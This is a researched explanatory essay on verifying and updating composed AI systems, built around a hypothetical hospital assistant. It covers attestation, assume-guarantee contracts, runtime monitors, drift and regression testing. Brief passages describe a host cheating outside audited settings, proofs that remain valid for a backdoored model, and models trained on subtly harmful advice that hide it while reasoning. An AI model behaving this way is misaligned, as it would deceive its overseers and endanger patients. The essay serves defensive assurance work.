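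Trusted hardware is easier to get. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all market confidential computing for AI, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) lists a service, Tinfoil, that ties a fingerprint of the weights to the hardware's measurement. A hospital willing to use an open-weight model could therefore get some attestation now. It could also audit an open-weight host itself with DiFR. At temperature zero the audit does not require a shared seed, but a host could behave honestly at that setting and cheat at others.

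### Identity and good behaviour

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) states that a checker accepts a zero-knowledge proof if and only if some set of weights fits the commitment and produces the given reply from the given prompt. The weights do not have to be good, or even be the ones somebody tested. To connect the proof to a safety evaluation, the evaluator could collect proofs with its own test responses. The hospital would then check its patients' replies against the same commitment.

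In the earlier example of six links, doubt about what the provider runs limited total confidence to 57%. If proofs raised that link from 60% to 99%, like the other five, the total would be 0.99⁶, or about 94%. This is a large gain in confidence that the test results still apply, but the results themselves may be bad. If the tested model tells one patient in 2,000 to halve a dose, the proven model will do so about as often, with a valid proof each time. The proofs would also be valid if the model had a backdoor.

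A proof would still help after such a reply, because the hospital could rule out a substituted model and look for the cause in the model itself, the prompt or the retrieved leaflets.

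## Reasoning from tested parts to the whole system

Suppose the hospital has good evidence about each component. The hosted model is the one somebody tested, the toolchain preserved the embedding model, and the filter did well in its vendor's tests. The hospital still has to show that the assembled assistant never tells a patient to change the dose of a prescribed medicine. Software engineers have a standard way to reason from parts to a whole, and it works very well for some systems.

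### The assume-guarantee rule

For ordinary programs, the method is called Hoare logic. *FM-Agent* (2026) explains it through contracts, with roughly this example: if x is greater than 0 before a program computes y = x + 1, then y is greater than 1 afterwards. Under this contract, whoever uses the code must ensure the first condition and can then rely on the second without reading the code. Engineers prove that each function meets its contract, and these proofs combine into a proof about the whole program.

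The assume-guarantee rule does the same for components that run together. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give its simplest form, which in words is:

- Part 1 ensures G whenever its input satisfies A.
- Part 2 ensures A.
- Therefore, the two parts together ensure G.

A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. In the hospital's assistant, part 1 could be the filter and part 2 the language model. The filter vendor might guarantee that the filter blocks every reply that tells a patient to change a dose, as long as the reply is in English, has at most 300 words and uses the standard names of medicines. If the model's replies always meet these conditions, no reply that tells a patient to change a dose gets through. The hospital doesn't have to rely on the model to avoid such replies. If it switched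 to another model, it would only have to check that the new model's replies also satisfy A.

### What the suppliers leave out

The hospital is unlikely to get a contract like this. A filter vendor may publish an accuracy score, but that doesn't show which replies the filter can handle or guarantee anything about a particular reply. The hospital can try to work out the assumption from the vendor's test data, if the vendor will share it. The harness can then enforce some of the assumption, since counting words is easy and detecting the language is fairly easy.

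Any guarantee will also be statistical, and the usual definition of satisfying a contract can mislead. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, counts a run as satisfying a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. This is standard logic, because a contract guarantees nothing when its assumption is false. But suppose a vendor tests 100 replies, of which 90 violate the assumption, and the filter handles five of the other ten correctly. The contract holds in 95% of runs, even though the filter works only half the time when its assumption is met. The hospital should ask for the filter's success rate on replies that meet the assumption, and for how often its own replies would meet it.

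Each component also receives inputs that differ from those in its supplier's tests. The vendor may have tested the filter on replies from another model, but at the hospital the filter receives replies that depend on the hospital's prompts and leaflets. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore argues that anyone combining probabilistic guarantees must keep each guarantee's assumptions about inputs.

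Suppose the language model breaks the rule about doses on 1% of messages in English and 21% of messages in other languages. If 5% of messages are in other languages, the overall rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%

A clinic where half the messages are in other languages would see 11% with the same model. Someone who assumed 2% there would be badly wrong, even though the original test was sound.

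### When the model and the filter fail together

Suppose the model fails on 2% of the hospital's messages, and the filter misses 5% of the bad replies in its vendor's tests. It is tempting to multiply:

2% × 5% = 0.1%

With 500 messages a day, a bad reply would reach a patient about once every two days. This calculation is right if the filter is equally likely to miss any kind of bad reply. But the 5% miss rate was measured on the vendor's collection of bad replies, and this model may fail in other ways. If the filter misses every kind of failure this model makes, the full 2% get through, or ten bad replies a day.

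The relevant figure is how often the filter misses this model's own failures. That rate could easily be high if the vendor built the filter on the same language model. For example, both might fail to recognise "you could skip the evening tablet" as a change of dose. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) suggest using different models in different layers, but expect the models' failures to remain somewhat correlated because leading models share much of their training data.

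Correlated failures make the filter less useful, because it is a backup and helps only if it works when the model fails. Correlation had the opposite effect on the six links in the earlier argument about total confidence. Any single failure broke that argument, so it helped if failures coincided.

The hospital can measure the miss rate directly. If it runs 3,000 realistic messages through the model, it should get about 60 bad replies, which a pharmacist would have to find. The engineers then run the filter on those 60. If the filter misses three, the estimate is 5%, but with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. At 14%, about 0.28% of messages would lead to a bad reply reaching a patient. Bensalem and colleagues note that estimates like these must be redone whenever the underlying model changes.

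Each measurement also covers only one combination of versions. If each of the assistant's six components has four versions, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 configurations, and testing one a day would take more than 11 years. About 20 well-chosen configurations can include every pair of versions, but they could still miss a fault that appears only when three particular versions are used together.

### Properties that joining can destroy

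With some properties, even perfect knowledge of the parts is not enough. Anderson, in *Security Engineering*, gives an example with a simple encryption device. It takes two secret inputs and combines them with a random string of bits called a one-time pad. The result goes to a public output, and a copy of the pad goes to a secret output. The device combines bits with XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. If the first input is 1011, the second is 0000 and the pad is 0110, the public output is

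1011 XOR 0000 XOR 0110 = 1101

Someone who sees only 1101 learns nothing about the inputs, because every pad is equally likely. Now suppose an engineer connects the secret output to the second secret input. This looks harmless, since it only joins one secret channel to another. But the second input is now the pad, so the public output is

1011 XOR 0110 XOR 0110 = 1011

The two copies of the pad cancel out, and the secret message appears in public.

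Daryl McCullough studied this kind of failure in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988). Noninterference means, roughly, that nothing secret users do affects what public users see. Two systems that each have this property can lose it when connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved if there is no feedback, and found a way of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes another property, restrictiveness, which is always preserved when restrictive systems are connected. Engineers who plan for this before building the parts can therefore sometimes choose a security property that the combined system will keep.

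The hospital's assistant has many feedback loops. The booking tool's response goes back into the language model, and earlier messages become part of later prompts.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) helps explain why some properties are harder to preserve when systems are combined. "This reply does not change a dose" is the easier kind, because anyone can check it by reading one reply at a time. "Replies reveal nothing about other patients" is harder because confidentiality depends on everything a system could have done. A public output is safe only if it could also have occurred with different secrets. Connecting two systems can rule out some of those possibilities, which can let an observer work out the secret. "Fewer than one reply in 1,000 changes a dose" is also harder, because an average applies to all possible runs together rather than to any single run.

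Fairness can fail in a similar way. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a definition under which people who are similar for the purposes of a task should have similar chances of each outcome. Suppose Ana and Beth are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to show each of them its advertisement 80% of the time. A grocery company bids for Ana 60% of the time and for Beth 20%, which is fair by its own standard because Ana buys more groceries. There is room for only one advertisement, and the grocery company wins if both bid. The chances of seeing the job advertisement are

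Ana: 80% × 40% = 32%

Beth: 80% × 80% = 64%

Two advertisers can each be fair, yet competition between them can leave one person twice as likely as another to hear about a job. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two nontrivial tasks, there are fair classifiers that produce an unfair result when they compete, whatever rule decides between them. The theorem does not imply that every pair of fair classifiers fails.

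They also found a simple fix, which is to pick one advertiser at random and let only that one decide whether to bid. If each is equally likely to be picked, Ana and Beth both see the job advertisement 40% of the time. However, the advertising space sometimes stays empty. Components that look unfair can also form a fair system, so tests of the parts alone can't show whether the whole system is fair.

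People can also misuse separately safe models by combining them to do something harmful that none of them would do alone.

### Soup and salad

Neumann and Singh think auditors should study the interactions between components directly. They call the cumulative effect of these interactions a cascade. Each component changes what the next one receives, and the changes can reinforce or cancel one another. Most audits examine either a model by itself or a finished application from outside, and both can miss the interactions between components.

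Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison between salad and soup. A cook can pick a bad tomato out of a salad, but nobody can remove one ingredient from a blended soup, and the soup's bad taste may come from a combination of ingredients that are each fine. They think AI supply chains are often more like soup, partly because components call one another repeatedly and run only under certain conditions. AI agents that choose their own tools make this worse, since the components can change from one request to the next.

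Their argument is plausible but conceptual. Their main example, the workplace chatbot that turns a passing complaint into a formal report, is hypothetical, and they do not measure how often cascades cause harm. They also overstate their case when they write that all supply chains have such interactions that current audits struggle to capture, since they accept elsewhere that some components stay separable. Engineers have built complex systems whose parts can be checked one at a time.

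### Where modular verification has worked

One of the best examples is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes a machine-checked proof that seL4's 10,000 lines of C code behave exactly as specified. Further proofs show that a program running on seL4 cannot gain more access than the system's policy allows or alter data it has no permission to change.

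In 2013, security testers hired by the American military research agency DARPA broke into an unmanned Boeing helicopter so thoroughly that they could have crashed it. Engineers then rebuilt its software around the seL4 kernel. In February 2017 the helicopter flew again while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick. The attackers took over some subsystems but could not make the flight unsafe.

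Klein and colleagues explain the design with a smaller aircraft, a quadcopter. Its camera and WiFi software run in a sealed compartment and can reach the flight computer only through one small component that checks whether commands are genuine. The engineers can therefore assume that the camera software is malicious and still show that it can't steer the aircraft. They had no proof that the whole system was secure, and most of its software was unverified. They also excluded some threats, such as radio jamming.

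CompCert, the verified C compiler, also works as a module because its proof covers any source program that has a defined meaning in C. Carmakers use a less mathematical version of the same idea. Under the car-safety standard ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a part before knowing which car will use it, if it writes down its assumptions about that use. The carmaker must then check that those assumptions hold in its car.

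These successes share several features that AI components mostly lack. Somebody wrote down precisely what each part should do and what it assumes. A mechanism such as the helicopter's kernel or the carmaker's checks enforces the boundaries between parts. The verified part stays the same until someone deliberately changes it. By contrast, nobody has a precise specification of a good answer to a patient, and a provider can change a hosted model without the hospital's knowledge.

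AI components often exchange ordinary text, and its meaning can change between one component and the next. If a language model sends a booking tool a request for an appointment on 05/06, the tool may interpret the date as 5 June or 6 May. The patient can get the wrong day even though both components satisfy their contracts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes the general point that contracts are not enough if an interface does not preserve the meaning they depend on.

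Engineers can test only some parts of the hospital's assistant separately. They can check the booking tool's permissions this way, but the effect of a leaflet passage on a reply depends on the prompt, the model and the rest of the conversation.

### A neural network on a taxiway

Researchers have tried to apply assume-guarantee reasoning to systems that contain a neural network. One such network is TaxiNet, part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the line using a camera picture. An ordinary controller uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight on. Păsăreanu and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees from it.

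1. They removed the network and the camera, and built a simplified model of the controller and the aircraft's movement. With perfect estimates, the aircraft stayed safe.
2. They then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, and had a program work out the least restrictive condition on the estimates that would still keep the aircraft safe. This condition is the assumption A.
3. To complete the argument, they would have had to prove that the network always satisfies A. They considered this infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the changing light exactly.

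They instead turned A into a monitor that checks each estimate as the aircraft moves and aborts if the condition fails. In the coarsest version, the monitor has seven states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. A model checker, a program that searches every possible state of a system, confirmed that the aircraft with the monitor stayed within both limits.

The monitor makes the aircraft safe by stopping it. The chance of an abort approaches 100% the longer the aircraft taxis, but much more slowly with a more accurate network. The proof applies to the simplified model, and a real aircraft could behave differently.

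*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses test pictures to estimate how often TaxiNet makes each kind of mistake, then calculates the risk to the aircraft. It treats bright and dark pictures separately because the network estimated the angle correctly in 91% of bright pictures but only 54% of dark ones. The table gives the worst-case chance, over two stretches of 20 steps, that the aircraft strays too far if it is at least 90% likely to start on the line and pointing straight ahead.

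| Lighting | Worst-case chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. The order of bright and dark stretches also matters, because an aircraft that drifts in the dark starts the next bright stretch in a worse position.

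Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for combining stretches. If the chance of an error is at most ε₁ in the first and ε₂ in the second, the chance over both is at most

1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)

If the figure for each stretch is 15%, the rule gives about 28% for both together. The rule applies only if the first stretch leaves the aircraft in a condition that the analysis of the second assumed. The errors don't have to be independent, because the second figure must hold for every starting condition that the assumption allows.

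The hospital could copy the separate measurements by testing messages about medicines separately from messages about appointments, and messages in English separately from those in other languages. The monitor is harder to copy because a language model can write more replies than anyone could list, whereas even the finest version of the TaxiNet study had only 303 possible estimates. A monitor is more realistic for booking requests, which have a fixed format.

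### Testing the whole system as a black box

An engineer might object that the hospital can skip this reasoning, send realistic messages through the finished assistant and read the replies. This test automatically includes undocumented modules, correlated failures and misread dates, and it needs nothing from the suppliers.

Testing the whole system can also settle the question about the model and the filter with a fairly small sample. If the filter misses all of the model's failures, 2% of messages lead to a bad reply. By the rule of three, 150 clean replies in a row would be decent evidence against this worst case, and a pharmacist could read that many in an afternoon. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 clean replies in a row. If it could gather only one kind of evidence, it should test the whole system.

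A black-box test covers only one configuration and messages like those in the sample. A test of TaxiNet only on sunny days would have produced excellent results. Messages that arrive while the main model is down may follow a route the test never used.

The test also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. Neumann and Singh point out that an outside audit may detect that something happened but not why. Suppose three replies in 3,000 tell a patient to halve a dose. The advice might have come from an old leaflet, the model might have invented it, or a filter might have cut the word "not". The hospital can find out more if it records what passes between the components, including the retrieved passages and the draft before filtering. Engineers can then replay the message and replace one component at a time, although they still can't look inside the model provider's service.

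A result for the whole system may no longer hold after an update to any part of it, and separate updates can interact. If engineers know which conclusions depend on which component, they can repeat only the work that an update affects. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes provable commitments for AI agents, gives the example of a payment provider that changes its access policy. Engineers can trace which proofs relied on the old policy and recheck only those. They still have to check that the parts are compatible, because compatibility depends on the combination of parts.

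### Limits, checks and tests of the assembled system

The hospital can reduce how much it has to prove by limiting what each part may do, as the helicopter's engineers did. The harness can take the patient's identity from the portal's login instead of the model's text, and use an access key that allows it only to move that patient's appointments. Even if an attacker controlled everything the model wrote, the assistant could not cancel another patient's operation. The hospital's engineers can check this limit without knowing anything about the model.

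Permissions can't stop a model from writing a dangerous sentence. But for questions about medicines, the harness could send an approved leaflet passage word for word and let the model choose only which passage. The model could still choose the wrong one, and some messages about medicines might not be recognised as such. Answers would also be less personal. Bensalem and colleagues warn that a safety layer can satisfy its contract by blocking everything, so the hospital should count the useful replies it loses.

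Checks at the interfaces can catch some failures as they happen. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent's sequence of tool calls. In its example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent then issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Separating the two helps to assign blame, because invalid authorisation is the policy service's fault and an excessive refund is the agent's.

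The hospital could write similar rules for bookings. These should include deadlines, such as requiring a confirmation within one minute. If a rule says only that the confirmation must arrive "eventually", a monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. The harness can also check that a reply meets the filter's assumptions about length and language, and send it to a member of staff if it doesn't.

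The engineers should then test the assembled assistant with the versions and settings that patients will use, but with a copy of the appointment calendar so that the tests don't move real appointments. They should also make parts of the assistant fail on purpose. For example, a badly written harness might send a reply unfiltered if the filter doesn't answer within a few seconds, and no test with a working filter would reveal this.

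The sample should include extra messages of less common kinds. If 5% of patients' messages are in languages other than English, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 150 of them. Even if none of the 150 replies failed, the failure rate for those patients could still be as high as 2%.

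## Managing updates made by different teams

A test of the assembled assistant covers the component versions running that day, but several teams can change those components without consulting one another. In one month, the hospital's pharmacists might revise a leaflet, its engineers upgrade the embedding model, the filter vendor retrain its filter, and the model provider change its routing. Even if each team tests its own change carefully, the assistant can get worse because of behavioural coupling, where one component depends on another's behaviour in ways nobody has recorded.

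### A search index with the wrong embedding model

The numbers an embedding model produces mean something only in relation to other numbers from the same model. Suppose the old model gives the ibuprofen leaflet the numbers (1, 0) and the parking leaflet (0, 1). The new model happens to use the two positions the other way round, so it turns a question about ibuprofen into (0, 1). The index measures similarity by multiplying the lists position by position and adding the results:

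ibuprofen leaflet: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

parking leaflet: 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

The search returns the parking leaflet with a perfect score. Nothing crashes, because the index received a list of the expected length and found the closest match.

Checking the length of the embeddings would catch some mismatches, but not one between Google's older and newer embedding models, which both produce 3,072 numbers by default, according to Google's *Embeddings* documentation. Google also tells developers to format queries and documents for the same task, so a small edit to the text before each query could weaken the search even with the right model.

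It is unclear how much worse the results get. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) searched old indexes with queries from a new model. Recall, the share of the right documents that a search finds, was between 59% and 72% of what rebuilt indexes gave. Vejendla also reports that an adapter, a small program that translates the new model's numbers into the old model's, restores 95% to 99% of the recall. But when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five kinds of adapter on another pair of models in *When the Bill Falls*, the best reached only 64%. A search with no adapter would probably do worse, so the loss may often be larger than Vejendla measured.

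On that pair, the old model with its own index found 83% of the relevant documents in its top ten results, and the new model found 88%. An adapter therefore had to keep about 95% of the new model's recall just to match the old system. Zhao and colleagues conclude that retiring the old index eventually requires re-encoding every document. That can take days for hundreds of millions of documents, but a hospital with a few thousand leaflets could do it quickly, and its main risk is that somebody forgets to do it.

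The engineers can keep this failure from going unnoticed by storing the embedding model's hash with the index and having the harness exit at startup if the running model's hash is different.

### "Changing anything changes everything"

The general principle, CACE ("Changing Anything Changes Everything"), comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015). The paper discusses it mainly for the inputs of a single model. If one input starts to behave differently, the importance of all the others may change too. The same goes for changes to settings and choices of training data.

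An update that improves one component can also harm the system that uses it. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has learned to compensate for a badly calibrated input and then performs worse when another team corrects that input. Suppose the hospital's filter has always given risk scores that are 0.1 too high, and the engineers have set the harness to block replies that score above 0.7. The vendor then fixes the error, which makes the filter more accurate, but a dangerous reply that used to score 0.75 now scores 0.65 and reaches the patient.

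The paper draws on experience and does not measure how often this happens. "Everything" is also too strong, because some parts of a system have enforced boundaries. For example, a new prompt cannot change which patient's appointments the booking tool's access key can reach.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes how separate updates can combine. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around its models. The API was unaffected, so a customer who tested the models through the API would have missed the problem.

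| Change | Dates | Models affected | What the first tests showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | A slight loss of quality and much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No fault |
| Prompt line that limited the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | No loss of quality |

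In the first change, Anthropic deliberately made medium effort the default because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic explained this in the product. Most users kept the new default, but many found the results worse, and Anthropic reversed the decision.

The second change had a bug. Claude's reasoning for each choice normally stays in the conversation, where the model can use it in later turns. Anthropic also keeps recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached text has expired and Anthropic has to process the whole conversation again. To save money, the engineers meant to delete the old reasoning once at that point, but their code deleted it on every later turn of the session. Claude had less and less record of its reasons as it worked, and users saw forgetfulness,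 repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also made the cache useless for later requests, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

This fault got past human and automated code reviews, tests of individual functions, tests of the whole program, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal trial involving message queues. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

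Anthropic later asked two models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the fault when it had access to the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 didn't find it. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew the code was faulty, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise.

The third change added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests showed no loss in performance. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. With the word limits in place, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower on one evaluation, so Anthropic removed the line.

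### Why the cause took weeks to find

Anthropic began investigating in early March and removed the last of the three changes on 20 April. Unlike a hospital, it controlled the models, the harness and the servers, and could look up the date of every change.

The timing of the three changes made their effects hard to tell apart. The first two overlapped for 12 days, and the third began six days after the second ended. Each affected a different share of users, so the complaints seemed to reflect a broad, inconsistent decline. An engineer who fixed one cause would still have seen complaints from people affected by another. Complaints also vary from week to week even when nothing has changed. Overlapping faults had slowed the company's investigation of the September 2025 compiler fault in the same way.

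Anthropic's staff often used a different version from customers. The company has since promised that more staff will use the exact public version. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever someone edits the prompt, and to release risky changes gradually after a "soak period" of limited use.

Records of recent changes to the hospital's system would be spread across several organisations. If the filter vendor and the model provider both changed something in the same week, the hospital's engineers might not learn of either change.

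### How many tasks a regression test needs

A regression test repeats old tasks after an update to find out whether anything has become worse. Small losses are hard to detect. Suppose the assistant passes 80% of tasks before an update and 77% after it. Engineers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If they test each version on a separate random set of tasks, the number they need per version is about

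n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the required chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number. Some tasks are simply harder than others, and with separate sets, one version may get more of the hard ones by luck. With shared tasks, only those whose result changes provide evidence of a difference. Suppose 5% of tasks go from pass to fail and 2% go from fail to pass. The score again falls by three points, but now

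n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 600

With a shared set, the engineers need 600 tasks instead of two sets of 2,900. The reduction depends on how closely the two versions agree. If their results on a task were unrelated, the shared set would also need about 2,900 tasks.

If teams test every update on the same tasks, engineers may gradually adjust their prompts to suit those tasks. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of tasks and a fresh one.

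Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds two precautions. One is to first compare two samples of replies from the same version, since any difference between them must be noise. The other is to count paraphrases of a question as one item, because a model tends to answer them alike, so 600 messages made from 100 questions provide less evidence than 600 separate questions.

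Changing a model's settings can also change its behaviour. Kaplan trained small models on medical advice, up to three quarters of it subtly harmful. When these models reasoned before answering, they behaved no differently on the tests from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, their behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. The models were small and the harmful training was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause this. But a hospital that tests with reasoning on and later turns it down to save money could expose a problem its tests had missed.

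Even large tests are poor at detecting changes in the rate of rare failures. If an update doubled the share of replies that tell a patient to change a dose, from 0.1% to 0.2%, the hospital would need about 23,500 separate messages per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 500 messages a day, that is 47 days of traffic for each version.

### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The table shows some of the success rates from the paper's revised version.

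| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84% | 51% |
| Writing code that passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code, after removal of any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 87% | 82% |
| Answering questions through a search agent | 1% | 38% |

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), replied that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. In the first version of the paper they were answering, the prime test used only prime numbers. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot nearly always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot nearly always guessed "composite". The June snapshot therefore did badly on the original test because its usual guess was wrong for every number in it.

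Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the revised scores still show a large fall. This may be compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, because the two tests used different kinds of composites. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, and more than half of all composites in that range are even, which makes them easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30. The March snapshot may have classified the easy composites correctly and guessed on the rest.

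Much of the fall came from a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions. The prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, but the June snapshot usually gave only an answer, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to four. Without that instruction, the scores were much closer, at 60% in March and 51% in June.

The difference between ability and behaviour is clearest in the code results. The June snapshot wrote better code but put formatting marks around it that stopped it from running. On another test, the snapshot almost never gave answers in the requested form, largely because it began them with a capital letter. If the hospital's harness expected booking requests in a strict format, a change this small could stop every booking. Narayanan and Kapoor were probably right that the study did not show a loss of ability, but they agreed that changes in behaviour can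 break products.

Cesarano and Monperrus cite this as a case where customers had no earlier version to return to. OpenAI's API actually offered both snapshots at the time of the study, though OpenAI kept old ones for only a few months.

### Later evidence of drift

Later studies also found that models' behaviour had changed while their names stayed the same, but rarely established the cause. Kaplan describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who used an alias to test ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

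A dated snapshot should be more stable, but results obtained with one can still change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot to evaluate an AI agent. In May 2026, the measured effect on the agent's preferences averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, it was exactly zero in all eight. The paper reports checking that the procedure and model name were the same, and calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That conclusion seems too confident, because a change in the surrounding service or a fault in the test could also produce eight exact zeros.

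Some behaviour stays stable between model versions. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) cites a study in which early and late versions of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases in management decisions. Overall, the evidence supports regular retesting, but it doesn't show that hosted models generally lose ability over time.

Test results can still reflect the form of an answer rather than its substance. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports 1.35 million trials on ten recent models. In all 23 configurations, factors other than the model's judgment of the question, such as the order of the options or a bias towards "yes", affected its answers. If the hospital uses a language model to grade its regression tests, it should vary how it asks for the grade. It should also grade the old and new replies with the same version of the grader, or a change in the grader could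 be mistaken for a change in the assistant.

### A procedure for each update

The hospital could manage changes in five steps.

1. Record the whole configuration. This includes the prompts, settings, embedding model, index, engine, filter and tool descriptions, as well as the name of the hosted model. For components that the hospital cannot inspect, the engineers record the date and whatever version the supplier reports.
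2. Tag every reply with the versions that produced it, as Cesarano and Monperrus propose. If a new index serves 10% of messages but accounts for 40% of complaints, the engineers know where to look first.
3. Run the regression tests on the complete new configuration before any patient uses it.
4. Release it gradually, changing one component at a time where possible. With 10% of traffic, the new version would answer about 350 messages in a week. If none of those replies were bad, that would rule out failure rates above roughly 0.9%, so this step catches only fairly common failures.
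5. Keep a way back, and practise using it. The engineers must restore coupled components together. If they put back the old embedding model but leave the new index in place, they create the mismatch they were trying to avoid.

Somebody has to decide when a test result should block an update. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that the deployer write "production contracts", or measurable rules for acceptable behaviour. The deployer groups its tests by type of risk, and a "compatibility gate" holds back any update that breaks a rule in any group. The hospital might group its tests into medicines, bookings and urgent symptoms, so that better replies about bookings could not offset worse ones about medicines.

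Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models, repeating each prompt three to five times. Database and login code stayed fairly stable, but some models failed tasks that required a strict data format. The method can therefore find differences between models, but the trial was too small to show how often a gate would make the right decision. The researchers also say they chose their pass marks by intuition.

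Small groups of test tasks make a gate unreliable. Suppose a group has 20 independent tasks and an update must pass at least 19. An update that passes 97% of such tasks in the long run would fail the gate 12% of the time, and one that passes 90% would pass the gate 39% of the time. The hospital should put more tasks in the groups where a mistake could hurt someone.

*RADE* suggests also measuring the share of requests that lead to a different type of outcome after an update. If 15 of 500 old messages now go to a nurse instead of getting an automatic reply, the figure is 3%. The change may be an improvement, but staff should read those 15 messages. The measure would miss a reply that changed from safe to dangerous, because the outcome would still be "answered".

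### Lockfiles and withdrawn models

Cesarano and Monperrus propose a lockfile for the complete AI system, which would pin models, prompts and indexes as well as software packages and state which of them belong together. A fragment for the hospital might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

```yaml
embedding_model: clinic-embed-base@4f1c2a9
search_index:
  hash: 83b0d1...
  requires: clinic-embed-base@4f1c2a9
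prompt:
  hash: 51d07e...
  tested_with: example-chat-2026-09-15
language_model:
  name: example-chat-2026-09-15
  local_copy: none
```

A program could read the "requires" line and reject an embedding model that doesn't fit the index. The "tested_with" line would warn an engineer who switched to another language model without retesting the prompt.

The last line shows the proposal's limit. A lockfile records which version the hospital wants, but only someone who holds the weights can run that version. Cesarano and Monperrus say that real enforcement needs either a local copy or a neutral registry whose history nobody can rewrite. The hospital can keep a copy of its embedding model, but a provider that keeps its weights secret normally offers neither a copy nor such a registry.

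*Auditing a Moving Target* distinguishes two kinds of change behind a model's name. In "version drift", the model stays the same but the provider changes how it delivers the model. In "product drift", the provider removes the model, replaces it or redirects requests to another one. A compatibility gate can reject a successor the provider offers in advance, but it cannot bring back a model the provider has withdrawn. If the provider changes the model without notice, the gate can only detect the change after patients have started to receive the changed model's replies.

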